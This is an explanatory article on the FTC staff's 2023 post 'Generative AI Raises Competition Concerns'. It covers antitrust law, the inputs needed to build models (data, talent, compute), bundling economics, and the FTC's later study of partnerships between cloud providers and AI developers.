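# The FTC's June 2023 Staff Post "Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns"

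## What the staff post is and the law behind it

"Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns" is a blog post published on 29 June 2023 by staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video. The staff were concerned that a few companies might come to control the data, skilled people and computing power needed to build it. They based their reasoning on economics and on what had happened in earlier technology markets, and reported no investigation.

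OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and the staff began the post by observing that such products had reached hundreds of millions of people within months. Lina Khan, appointed by President Biden in 2021, chaired the FTC and wanted it to use its powers more widely than it had before her. The post's footnotes cite two projects from her tenure. In January 2023 the FTC had proposed a rule against non-compete clauses, which keep employees from leaving for a rival. It had also opened an inquiry into the business practices of cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet.

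The FTC's Bureau of Competition and Office of Technology produced the post. The bureau houses the agency's antitrust lawyers, who review mergers, investigate business conduct and take companies to court. The work of its Technology Enforcement division includes cloud computing and artificial intelligence, according to the FTC's current description of the bureau. The Office of Technology was about four months old. The FTC had launched it in February 2023 to support law enforcement and policy work, under chief technology officer Stephanie Nguyen. In Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*, Nguyen described plans to hire about 12 people, which would roughly double the agency's in-house technologists. The post ends by thanking 15 named contributors, including Nguyen. Both offices were still on the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025) in December of that year, after Khan's time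 as chair had ended.

### What weight the post carries

FTC staff wrote the post, and it is not a decision by the commissioners who head the agency. It is not legally binding on companies or courts.

The FTC (2025) explains in a memo on its powers that it must go through several steps to impose a binding order. The commissioners must first have "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law, and issue a complaint. If the company contests it, an administrative law judge at the agency hears the case and recommends either an order or a dismissal. Either side can appeal to the full Commission, and a company that loses there can go to a federal appeals court. The staff post comes before all of these steps. The staff noted that the chipmaker Nvidia had dropped its $40 billion purchase of Arm after an FTC challenge, and they cited reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were limiting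 customers' access to scarce server chips, but they accused nobody of breaking the law in generative AI.

*Generating Scrutiny*, a client note from the law firm Vinson & Elkins, called the post the FTC's "clearest signal of its intent to scrutinize the emerging AI sector". This mattered to the firm because an investigation can take up a great deal of a company's money and time before the FTC has to meet any legal standard. The agency can send a subpoena or a civil investigative demand, which is similar but can also require written answers to questions. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to report on their business for a market study, even if it has no case in mind. *Antitrust Agencies Identify Generative AI Concerns*, in TechREG Chronicle, reports that in November 2023 the FTC made it easier for its staff to issue civil investigative demands about AI, so the firm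 was right at least about where the agency's attention was heading.

The press mostly repeated the warning. Reuters' *US antitrust enforcer says generative AI 'raises competition concerns'* (2023) appeared the same day and consists largely of quotation. A day later, Hickman's *FTC Says It's Watching AI Inputs For Competition Concerns* (2023) described the agency as "ringing alarm bells". Some lawyers overstated what the post contains. Regulatory Oversight's *Addressing Competition Concerns in the Developing Generative AI Industry* (2023) describes the FTC as analysing risks and proposing solutions, but the staff proposed little beyond enforcing existing law and letting workers change jobs freely.

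Perkins Coie's *FTC Sets Sights on Generative AI* (2023) offered companies more practical advice. It recommended that they record, when they make an exclusive deal, how it lowers costs or improves the product, keep track of customers who ask to buy two products together, and take more care with exclusivity once their market share passes 30%. All of this advice comes from older antitrust law, and the staff post gave no thresholds or safe harbours. Law firms also sell advice about antitrust risk, so they have little reason to play down a signal from the FTC.

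Vinson & Elkins warned clients about the staff's argument but did not find it persuasive. The firm pointed out that having an advantage over newcomers is not illegal, and that the staff had not explained how an advantage in data, talent or computing power would lead to the unlawful exclusion of rivals. This criticism seems fair, because the staff listed practices that might break the law without saying when they would. The firm also argued that so much investment and so many new companies suggested that people in the market did not think it futile to enter. This argument is weaker, because investors can be wrong, and because a start-up that rents all its computing power from an established company also counts as a new entrant.

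### The law a case would need

The oldest statute behind the post is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 bans agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain trade, most plainly price-fixing. Section 2 bans monopolising a market, and attempting or conspiring to do so. Monopolising means gaining or keeping market power by shutting rivals out, so a firm that wins most of a market with a better product does not violate Section 2. Except with cartels, courts mostly apply the rule of reason, under which they consider the particular market, the effect of the practice and the business justification for it. An exclusive contract or a bundle of products can therefore be lawful for one company and unlawful for another.

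Mergers fall mainly under the Clayton Act of 1914. Section 7 prohibits mergers and acquisitions whose effect, in the words of the FTC's guide to the antitrust laws, "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to tend to create a monopoly. The word "may" allows the government to act on a prediction of harm instead of waiting for it to happen. A 1976 amendment requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before completing certain deals, depending on the deal's value and the size of the parties, and then to wait. If either agency wants to investigate further, it sends a "second request" for documents, and the companies cannot lawfully close the deal until they have complied and a further waiting period has passed.

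Section 5 of the FTC Act, also from 1914, is the broadest and least settled of these provisions. It prohibits "unfair methods of competition in or affecting commerce," a phrase Congress did not define. It covers anything that would violate the Sherman or Clayton Acts, as well as other conduct that harms competition but falls outside those acts. When the FTC challenges conduct only on that second basis, lawyers call it a "standalone" Section 5 case.

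Only the FTC can bring cases under the FTC Act. Individuals and businesses cannot sue under it, according to the agency's public guide to enforcement. By contrast, a business harmed by a Sherman Act violation can sue for three times its losses. Section 5 of the FTC Act covers a wide range of conduct, but a successful competition case under it usually results in an order to stop, and the company is fined only if it then disobeys the order.

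The staff put their list of worrying practices under the heading "Possible Unfair Methods of Competition", which is the language of Section 5. Suppose a cloud provider with a large market share, but no monopoly, gives worse terms to AI start-ups that compete with its own partner. A Section 2 case would be hard to win without monopoly power, but Section 5 might still cover the conduct. That depends on how far Section 5 goes beyond the older statutes, and the FTC has changed its official position on this twice in the past decade or so.

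For its first hundred years the agency offered no general guidance. In 2015 it adopted a single page of principles. The FTC (2021) withdrew that page in July, when Khan and two fellow commissioners called it shortsighted. JD Supra's *FTC Issues New Policy on Unfair Methods* reports that on 10 November 2022 the commissioners voted 3–1 for a new, much broader statement, over the dissent of Christine Wilson, the only Republican appointee. In announcing it, the FTC claimed that Congress had given the agency a unique authority to police unfair practices "beyond what the other antitrust statutes cover", and that the earlier policy had kept it from using that authority in full. Under the statement, conduct is unfair if it goes beyond competing on the merits, for example by being coercive or exploitative, and tends to harm competitive conditions. *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding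 Unfair Methods of Competition* shows Khan relying on the text of the Act, in which Congress "empowered and directed" the Commission to prevent such methods, which on that reading makes enforcement a duty as well as an option.

The statement carries more authority than the staff post because commissioners voted for it, but it is not law either. *FTC Intends To Expand Scope of Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2022), by the law firm Cravath, treats it as an enforcement agenda, a guide to what the FTC would probably investigate. The statement was still in effect in April 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, criticizes the statement as vague and doubts that the FTC's current leadership agrees with it.

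The Chamber's best evidence is the FTC's record in court. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the FTC need not rest a finding of unfairness on antitrust considerations alone. The agency then brought standalone cases against a publisher of airline timetables, a lumber company and makers of a gasoline additive, and lost all three in federal appeals courts between 1980 and 1984. Among the courts' reasons were that the FTC had no clear test for telling proper conduct from improper, and that businesses could not know how to comply. After those defeats the FTC mostly kept to conventional theories and to narrow standalone matters, such as a firm's unaccepted invitation to a rival to fix prices. The appeals court decisions are old, and it is uncertain how a court today would treat a standalone case about cloud contracts or AI products.

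Interest in the power continued after Khan left. On 14 September 2026 Mark Meador, a sitting commissioner, called for the FTC to use Section 5 on difficult and changing market practices and to develop clearer rules through the resulting cases. Meador also criticized Khan's leadership of the agency, accusing her of "subordinating its mission to her own ambitions", according to *FTC’s Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan* (Keith, 2026), and said its leaders had historically preferred cases they could clearly win. The commissioner wanted more market studies too, and credited past FTC research with helping to bring about at least 15 acts of Congress between 1918 and 1998. Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority* calls the plan ambitious and notes that the FTC has rarely invoked the power. The following month, in Law360's *Parsing The Latest Signals On FTC Section 5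 Enforcement*, lawyers at the firm Axinn told businesses to expect continued scrutiny of conduct beyond traditional antitrust violations, with technology among the likely areas.

A speech by one commissioner has no more legal force than a staff blog post. The speech also came after a change in who controls the agency. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court rejected the legal limits on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners, overruling a 1935 precedent (Alston & Bird, 2026). The White House now partly determines how boldly the FTC uses Section 5.

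### How a generative model is made

The staff's argument depends on which stages of building a model are expensive, so the post first briefly describes the process. Many developers build a model in three steps, and a different company can carry out each one.

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters, and pre-training is the first stage of training it. A computer runs through an enormous body of text, has the model predict what comes next at each point, and adjusts the parameters to make the prediction a little better. The result is a base model, which has broad ability in language (or in images, if the developer trained it on those) but is not specialized for a particular task. The staff's example was an unfinished sentence about a family taking their pet goat somewhere, which a base model might complete with "park", "vet" or "farm".

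Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular use, such as turning a base model into a chatbot that answers questions. It usually needs far less computing power than the initial training. The staff mentioned one technique, LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), that can run on consumer-grade graphics chips. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, or nearly 17 million, a typical setting trains about 65,000 new ones.

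The last step, for some kinds of model, is customisation. The staff's example was prompt engineering, in which a developer, without further training the model, gives the chatbot written instructions, for example to refuse harmful questions or imitate a certain manner.

A company can do the later steps cheaply, then, but only if it has a base model to start from. It can train its own at great cost, come to terms with a firm that already has one, or download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are available to anyone. (The staff wrote "open-source", the common term at the time.)

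Training a base model takes a great deal of compute, the processing power that developers use to prepare data, train a model and run it for customers. Most of it comes from specialised chips, above all graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many similar calculations at once. These chips are expensive to buy and operate, so new companies typically rent them through a cloud service. The staff noted that only a handful of firms sold such services. Some of those firms, including Microsoft and Google, were also selling their own generative AI products.

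## The post's argument, from scarce inputs to unfair conduct

The FTC staff argued first that a few firms might control the data, talent and computing power behind generative AI, and second that those firms could use that control to hold back rivals, sometimes illegally. Each claim needs its own support, because a firm can control a scarce input and still deal fairly with everyone who wants it. The staff added that if much of the economy comes to depend on generative AI, whoever controls its inputs will have influence well beyond the AI business.

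### Data

Pre-training takes very large datasets, which the staff thought established companies could assemble more easily. A firm that runs a search engine or a social network has years of data from its users, often in more detail than a newcomer could get. It has also had time to build its own tools for collecting data and for scraping it (copying it automatically from websites). The gap may be wider in health care and finance, where regulation is tighter and little of the data is widely available. The staff acknowledged that simply having a lot of data is lawful, but thought it might still keep competitors out.

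Vipra and Korinek (2023) reached a similar view three months later in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, published by Brookings, which receives support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. They cited an estimate that the public internet holds about 100 trillion words, and a forecast that developers would run out of professionally edited text by 2024. As developers use up the free text, private emails, searches and documents become more valuable, and the large technology companies control most of those.

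The main objection is that more data eventually stops helping. *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (Auer and Manne, 2024) responds to comments on data that the FTC sent to the US Copyright Office in October 2023, but its reasoning applies equally to the staff post. Auer and Manne argue that a newcomer needs only enough data, which is much less than having the most. Meta had worked on chatbots for years and had perhaps the world's largest collection of real chats, yet OpenAI, which had no such collection, produced the first great success. In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2025), Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, and Satya Marrar treat data as a capital cost like any other, which a start-up can meet by raising money and then buying, licensing or scraping what it needs. They call a cost a barrier to entry only if it hinders newcomers in a way that leaves consumers worse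 off than they would be with government intervention.

OpenAI's success is good evidence that a platform's private data did not decide the first round of competition, but it is weaker evidence about later rounds. Abbott and Marrar acknowledge that developers have already trained on much of the public web, and that a growing share of what is there now is AI output, which can make a model worse. Diminishing returns also don't help a start-up that has no patient records, since a model improves most from the first ones. But the staff's point about specialised fields is weaker when the customer owns the scarce data and can take it to any supplier. Vipra and Korinek observe that a health care provider already holds its own treatment data and can use it to fine-tune a model it gets from someone else.

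### Talent

Few people know how to build these models, and the staff expected companies to have trouble finding and keeping those who do. Because models go out of date quickly, a company needs such people continuously, along with others who can turn a model into a product. The staff feared that powerful firms would respond to the shortage by making it hard for workers to leave, particularly through non-compete clauses.

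A 2021 McKinsey survey cited by Vipra and Korinek found that 32% of respondents had great difficulty hiring AI data scientists and another 46% had some difficulty. Training researchers takes years, so higher pay does not quickly produce more of them, and a newcomer has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leading companies. That makes entry expensive, but bidding for workers is also part of normal competition. The harm the staff described requires something more, such as a contract that stops an engineer from accepting a better offer. California, home to many of the leading AI companies, has long refused to enforce most non-competes, which limits how much of the problem these contracts can explain. Some employees also leave to compete with their former employer, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

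### Computing power and chips

The case for compute is stronger. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost over $100 million, and a report that Microsoft spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI's models. A developer pays most of this before it has any customers, while answering one more question costs little. A $100 million expense falls from $100 per customer to $1 as the number of customers grows from one million to 100 million. An entrant therefore has to become large to match an established firm's cost per customer. But Vipra and Korinek did not expect these costs to deter entry for long at the performance level models had then reached. They thought the serious barrier was the cost of building larger and more capable models.

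The chip shortage of 2023 made things harder for newcomers, most of whom rent computing power from a few cloud providers. The staff also worried about concentration among chipmakers, and could point to the FTC's challenge to Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm. Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to many other companies, some of which compete with Nvidia. The FTC alleged that the merger would stifle competition in several kinds of processor, including chips for cloud providers. As Arm's owner, Nvidia would have had a reason to give its rivals worse terms or later access. Nvidia gave up the purchase in 2022, while regulators in Britain and the European Union were also examining it. The FTC's challenge helped end the deal, but no court ruled on its theory, so we don't know whether the FTC would have won.

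A shortage does not prove that anyone has market power. Prices also rise and customers also wait in competitive markets when demand grows faster than factories can expand. Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, stresses the difference between an input that is costly and one that a firm unlawfully keeps from its rivals, and antitrust law does make that distinction. A shortage still matters to the staff's argument because a cloud provider that also sells AI has to decide which customers wait. When all of them are waiting, a start-up can't easily tell whether the provider has deliberately made it wait longer. The staff also asserted, without offering evidence, that firms in highly concentrated markets are more prone to break the law.

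### What cheap fine-tuning leaves out

Fine-tuning is so cheap, especially with LoRA, that it might seem to solve the problem. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, described the technique, which they had developed at Microsoft. The added parameters form two thin matrices, B and A, and their product corrects the original grid, or weight matrix, W:

W′ = W + BA

The developer chooses how thin A and B are by setting a number called the rank. For a 4,096-by-4,096 grid at rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 32,768 values, so the developer trains 65,536 in all, one for every 256 in the original. Multiplying B by A gives a full-size correction. This correction cannot represent every possible change to W, but Hu and colleagues found that simple corrections were enough for the tasks they tried.

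On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. That is still far more than a consumer graphics card holds, so the staff's remark about consumer hardware applies to smaller models. When LoRA used a rank of 4 and corrected only some of the matrices, the file for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. According to *S-LoRA* (2023), people had made hundreds of thousands of these add-ons by late 2023.

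None of them works alone. The 35-megabyte file is a set of changes to a 350-gigabyte model, and running the result requires both. If a start-up rents access to the base model from a large developer, that developer can raise the price or launch a competing product.

### Open models, and who can close them

An open-weight model removes much of that risk, because a start-up can run it on any hardware it can get. The staff were hopeful about this, citing image generation as evidence. In 2022, after major advances in closed models, developers released open ones with similar abilities. Stable Diffusion, released about four months after OpenAI's DALL-E 2, fits this description. The staff reported that the open models soon surpassed the closed ones that had inspired them, and that nearly anyone could now adapt one with a small dataset and cheap hardware. They gave no measurements, and it was uncertain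 whether the same would happen with language models, which cost far more to train.

They also described a tactic called "open first, closed later", in which a firm gives its technology away to attract developers and customers, gathers data and grows, and then closes the system once leaving has become difficult. The post names no firm that did this. Vipra and Korinek describe a milder version, in which a company releases a model for free and earns money from related services such as hosting, since some open models are easy to use only on their maker's own hosting. A company cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, so the main risk is that it will close the next version. A business that has built its product around that family of models may then be left with one that is becoming outdated.

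The staff warned that open models can also be misused. Malicious users had removed the built-in limits on what open image generators would produce and made intimate images of people without their consent. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can at least refuse such requests.

### Cutting rivals off

The rest of the post is about how a powerful firm might use the conditions the staff has described. Two terms from Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* help sort the possibilities. Input foreclosure means cutting a rival off from something it needs to make its product, and customer foreclosure means cutting it off from buyers.

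Exclusive dealing can do either. Suppose a cloud provider agrees to reserve its newest chips for one AI developer. If the provider has a tenth of the available capacity, the developer's rivals can rent the rest and lose little. If the provider has most of the capacity, they may be unable to train a competitive model. To win a case, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the arrangement closes off a substantial part of the market and harms competition, and that its business benefits do not outweigh the harm. Perkins Coie pointed clients to *McWane v. FTC*, a case about iron pipe fittings, in which the court condemned an arrangement that denied rivals "distribution sufficient to achieve efficient scale". That reasoning would apply well to AI because developers bear so much of their cost before the first sale.

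Exclusivity can also be useful. Abbott argues that the owner of a valuable dataset may be willing to license it only on exclusive terms. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers as a sensible division of labour, in which one side brings money and computers and the other research. Barnett suggests that without Microsoft, OpenAI might still be a little-known start-up. This is a good reason not to condemn partnerships in general, but it doesn't establish whether a given partnership needed to be exclusive.

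A cloud provider could also discriminate without signing an exclusive contract, by giving its own AI division and its partners better prices or earlier access than newcomers get. The staff saw a similar risk with APIs, the connections through which one company's software uses another company's model. A firm that sells both API access and its own chatbot has an incentive to offer terms that protect the chatbot. Such cases are hard to win under the Sherman Act because a company may usually choose whom it deals with. Abbott and Marrar explain that a plaintiff has to show something like a monopolist giving up short-term profit to exclude a rival, and that it helps if the two had done business before. The broader reach of Section 5 would matter most for a start-up that never got access and so has no such history.

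Finally, a large firm could use acquisitions to avoid competition. It could buy a promising rival before that rival becomes a threat, or buy an application that others rely on and cut off their access. It could also buy several complementary applications and sell them as a package. Even Abbott wants enforcers to examine purchases of significant young rivals. But an acquisition is harder for the government to challenge in court when the buyer and the target do not compete directly. TechREG Chronicle quotes a Justice Department official, Markus Brazill, on the difficulty of getting a court to make "a predictive leap" with few precedents.

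### A bundle in numbers

The staff's first example of a possible unfair method was bundling, which is the hardest to judge because customers often like it. Suppose a buyer needs one AI assistant and values a start-up's at $12 a month and an incumbent's at $10. Each costs $5 a month to supply.

If the two compete separately, the incumbent can cut its price to $5 before it starts losing money. At that price, the buyer gains $5. The start-up, whose product is better, can match that gain by charging $7 and win the sale by charging slightly less. It then earns nearly $2 a month, and the buyer comes out about $5 ahead.

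Now the incumbent adds its assistant, at no extra charge, to office software that the buyer already pays for. The buyer gets an assistant worth $10 for free, and the start-up's product is worth only $2 more. The buyer will therefore pay at most $2 for a product that costs $5 to supply. The start-up loses the sale, even though its product is better and its costs are no higher.

The buyer gains at first, because a free assistant worth $10 a month leaves them $5 better off than one worth $12 that costs $7. But if the start-up closes and the incumbent later raises the price of the office software, that gain shrinks. An increase of $5 a month wipes it out, and a larger one leaves the buyer worse off than under competition. Whether the bundle harms anyone in the long run depends on whether rivals survive or new ones appear, and on what the incumbent charges once they are gone, so legal analysis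 of the bundle considers its effects.

The verdict would also change if building the assistant into the office software made the assistant work better, so that it was worth $13. The incumbent would then deserve to win. Barnett stresses that exclusion harms competition only when the excluded rival is at least as efficient as the incumbent. The start-up in the example meets that test, but in a real case a court would have to determine whether the rival did.

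Tying is the stricter arrangement, in which a customer cannot get one product without buying another. In *Jefferson Parish* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a hospital that required surgery patients to use its chosen firm of anaesthetists. A plaintiff has to show that buyers see two separate products, that the seller won't supply the first without the second, that it has enough power over the first to force buyers to take the second, and that the tie significantly affects competition in the market for the second. The hospital won because it lacked the necessary market power. For discounted bundles, where customers can still buy the items separately, Perkins Coie notes that courts are suspicious when a seller with a large market share includes something priced below cost. In the example, the incumbent charges nothing extra for the assistant, which costs $5 to supply.

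According to an old argument, a monopolist has no reason to do any of this. Barnett illustrates it with a company that has a monopoly on shoemaking machines and makes its customers buy its leather as well. The company could already charge as much for the machines as customers would pay, so if it overcharges for leather, it has to lower the price of the machines. From the late 1950s, this reasoning persuaded many scholars, and later the courts, that most tying has innocent explanations.

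The argument fails when the second product might one day threaten the first. In the 1990s Microsoft built a free web browser into Windows and used restrictive contracts to keep a rival browser, Netscape, out of the main channels for reaching customers. The government's theory was that Netscape might have become a base for other software and made Windows less necessary. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its monopoly, but it sent the separate tying claim back to a lower court to weigh harms against benefits. Barnett, who is sceptical about most antitrust action in AI, accepts that the theory makes economic sense where the facts support it. An AI assistant that can write documents and build spreadsheets might threaten office software in much the same way, and the assistant's maker would then have good reason to fear a free rival assistant built into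 the office package.

### When size feeds on itself

The staff thought two features of the market could make these problems worse. One is network effects. A chatbot with many users gets more feedback, which its developer uses to improve it, and the improvement attracts more users. A company that entered the market early could stay ahead even of a rival with better engineers. The staff wrote that such effects could "supercharge" a firm's ability and incentive to compete unfairly.

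The argument about network effects is one of the weaker parts of the post. Vipra and Korinek, who were worried about concentration, judged these effects in AI to be minor so far compared with the advantages of scale in production. Abbott and Marrar point out that people join a social network because others are on it, but they don't need their friends to use the same chatbot. The feedback loop is real, but its strength depends on how much a developer can learn from users' conversations, which the staff did not estimate.

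The other feature is lock-in. The staff noted that cloud providers may charge egress fees, which a customer pays to move its own data out. At 5 cents a gigabyte, a start-up with a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would pay $50,000 to leave. If a rival provider would save it $3,000 a month, it would need about 17 months to recover the fee. A large AI developer would hardly notice that amount, so the fee deters small customers most. Abbott and Marrar reply that businesses can now use software to switch easily between AI models. That software helps a company that uses models, but does little for one whose training data is stored with a single cloud provider.

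### Whether "could" is enough

Almost every claim in the post contains a "may" or a "could". Barnett compares regulators who act on such claims to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He argues that harm has not had time to occur in a new market, and that regulators who predict wrongly may block arrangements that would have helped newcomers. Abbott adds that the cost of complying with new rules falls hardest on small firms.

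Stucke and Ezrachi give the best reply in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*. Many competition officials have told them that their agencies missed or underrated the forces that let Google, Meta and others become dominant. By the time the agencies brought cases, that dominance was entrenched, and years of litigation did not restore competition. Stucke and Ezrachi argue that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it. Waiting for proof of harm can therefore make competition harder to restore, though the same reasoning could justify acting against almost any successful young company.

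Economists' forecasts are a reason for both sides to be modest. In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek described a market in which OpenAI had a commanding lead. Fourteen months later, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they found fierce competition and treated concentration as a future risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, thought it "too early to say how competition will develop" but still saw risks that deserved attention.

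Much of the criticism concerns pre-emptive regulation, which the staff did not propose. To bring a case under existing law, the FTC would need facts about particular companies. The staff also wrote that if open base models kept up with the best private ones, the cost of pre-training would matter much less to a newcomer. In that case, their concern about computing power could prove too pessimistic.

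## What the FTC's later studies found

In the year and a half after the 2023 post described what powerful firms could do to their rivals, the FTC gathered evidence about what some of them were doing. It began with the inquiry into cloud computing that the post had mentioned in a footnote. Nick Jones, one of the post's contributors, wrote the FTC's summary of the results in November 2023. The agency had received 102 public comments, mostly about competition. A number of them complained about egress fees, which had also worried the staff in June. Others objected to discounts for customers who promise to spend a minimum amount, because those customers may buy everything from one provider even when a rival offers a better service. Some also described investors who fund AI start-ups with credits that work only on the investor's own cloud, an arrangement the post had not mentioned.

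The summary refers readers back to the 2023 post but adds only a little support for it. Anyone could comment, including the cloud providers' rivals, and Jones gave no figures for how many customers had stayed with a provider because of a fee or a contract.

The FTC held a Tech Summit on AI on 25 January 2024. O'Brien (2024), in *FTC launches inquiry into artificial intelligence deals such as Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*, reported that Khan opened the summit by announcing a study of whether such deals let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access". According to FedScoop's *Federal Trade Commission announces market inquiry between AI developers and cloud service*, Khan also said the agency would seek the deletion of unlawfully collected data and of AI models that threaten fair competition or trick the public. The speakers mostly offered opinion and anecdote. A law professor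 from Vanderbilt University feared that cloud companies would build other people's ideas into their own products, a concern similar to the one about bundling in the post. A reporter passed on the complaint of a start-up that had raised money for an idea and then found that OpenAI, with $13 billion behind it, was pursuing the same one, which OpenAI is allowed to do.

In July 2024, FTC technologists revisited the hopes for open models that staff had expressed in the post, in *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*. Jung, in *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting*, quoted them as finding that such models encourage competition, give consumers more choice and reduce costs, and noted that they also discussed risks. In a speech to start-up founders that month, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator*, Khan said the costs of scarce inputs, namely talent, computing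 power and data, had given the biggest technology companies a head start. She thought open-weight models could lower the barriers for everyone else.

Competition authorities abroad had similar concerns. Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024), in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, gave the shared position of the European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, the US Justice Department and the FTC. They listed chips, computing power, data and expertise as inputs that a few companies might control, and warned that large firms could use partnerships to neutralise a competitor. They also warned that writers and artists might find too few buyers for their work and so have to accept poor terms. Khan signed the statement, which helps explain why it resembles the 2023 post. It does not cite the post and contains no new evidence.

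### How the partnership study worked

The study that Khan announced at the summit produced much better evidence because the companies had to answer. The FTC sent compulsory orders under Section 6(b) to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, asking about three partnerships: Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic. Staff chose these partnerships because press reports suggested they were the largest of their kind.

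Each company had to hand over the partnership agreements, explain the reasons for them and describe how much influence the partners had over each other in practice. It also had to provide senior managers' analyses of how the deal might affect competition. The companies also had to provide management documents since January 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access and conditions in the cloud and AI businesses, along with anything they had given other governments on these subjects. They supplied material until September 2024. The FTC published the results on 17 January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

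Staff took the headline sums from press reports and company announcements:

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment linked to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

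The confidential documents supplied details of the partnerships' terms, but because the law protects trade secrets, the published report seldom names the company that wrote a document. It typically attributes a practice to "at least one" provider, so readers often can't tell which partnership was involved.

### Investments that return as revenue

Much of the invested money returned to the investors as payments for cloud computing. According to press reports, Anthropic had agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, which matches Amazon's first $4 billion of investment. Suppose that supplying this computing costs Amazon $2.5 billion. Amazon's stake in Anthropic then has a net cost of $2.5 billion, because the $4 billion it invested comes back as revenue (unless Anthropic would have bought the computing from Amazon anyway). Anthropic's reported spending commitment to Google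 is larger than Google's whole investment.

One of the cloud companies had said publicly that a separate team made its investment decision, apart from the spending commitment. The internal documents suggested that more than one company saw the investment and the commitment as linked. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another thought it had little to lose by building computing capacity for its partner, because if the partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it itself. The press releases did not reveal this, and it makes the partnerships look more like sales contracts than the public accounts did.

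The investors also got some influence. At least one agreement gave a cloud provider's leaders the right to be consulted, and Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. The post had warned that large firms might buy young rivals, and at least some of the five companies recognised that a provider might acquire its partner, though others were less keen on the idea.

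### Computing power

The documents support the staff's claim that computing power was scarce. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote internally that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of GPU capacity and could not commit to long contracts. A provider also complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its GPUs, and that this encouraged hoarding. The shortage continued into 2024, when Microsoft and Amazon told investors that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted.

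The post's more serious concern was that a provider might make start-ups wait to protect its own AI business or its partner's. The admission about start-ups doesn't prove that, because a provider with no financial interest in AI models would also prefer a customer who signs for several years to one who wants chips for two weeks. The FTC staff said that a stake in one developer might give a provider a reason to limit supply to others, but they cited no instance of a provider doing so and did not know whether this provider had since found capacity for the start-ups.

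Some of the developers' discounts were much larger than certain discounts the providers advertised to the public, which reached about 56% over three years for some Google GPU services. But the study did not cover what other big customers had negotiated privately, so it is unclear whether the developers got special treatment or an ordinary bulk discount. One publicly known case of preferential treatment was the supercomputer that Microsoft announced in 2020 it had built exclusively for OpenAI.

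By then a newcomer also needed far more than the estimated $100 million cost of training GPT-4. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of models then in training at close to $1 billion and expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. At least one company in the study believed that only a few developers could surpass the best existing models, and it saw partnerships with cloud providers as an important way to get enough computing power to stay ahead. This supports the staff's view that computing power is a barrier to entry, but it also supports Barnett's defence of partnerships, since a developer without a rich partner might not have been able to compete.

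### Talent, and the link to the 2023 post

Talent is the subject where the later report openly builds on the earlier post, citing it in notes 224 and 227 for the claims that skilled people may influence how fast generative AI develops and that their skills are relatively rare. The companies' documents support these claims. One described the "talent bar" as "exceptionally high", and another stated that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model. A third attributed progress mainly to money and computing power, though also strongly to talent.

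In 2023, staff had also feared that powerful firms would stop workers from leaving. The report's only evidence on this is older and comes from an FTC study of 616 acquisitions that Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had made without having to notify the government. More than 75% of those deals included non-compete clauses for founders and key employees. By contrast, at least one of the AI partnerships let employees of one company join teams at the other and spend most of their time there, and one company described such employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Staff left open whether the partnerships would concentrate talent in a few firms.

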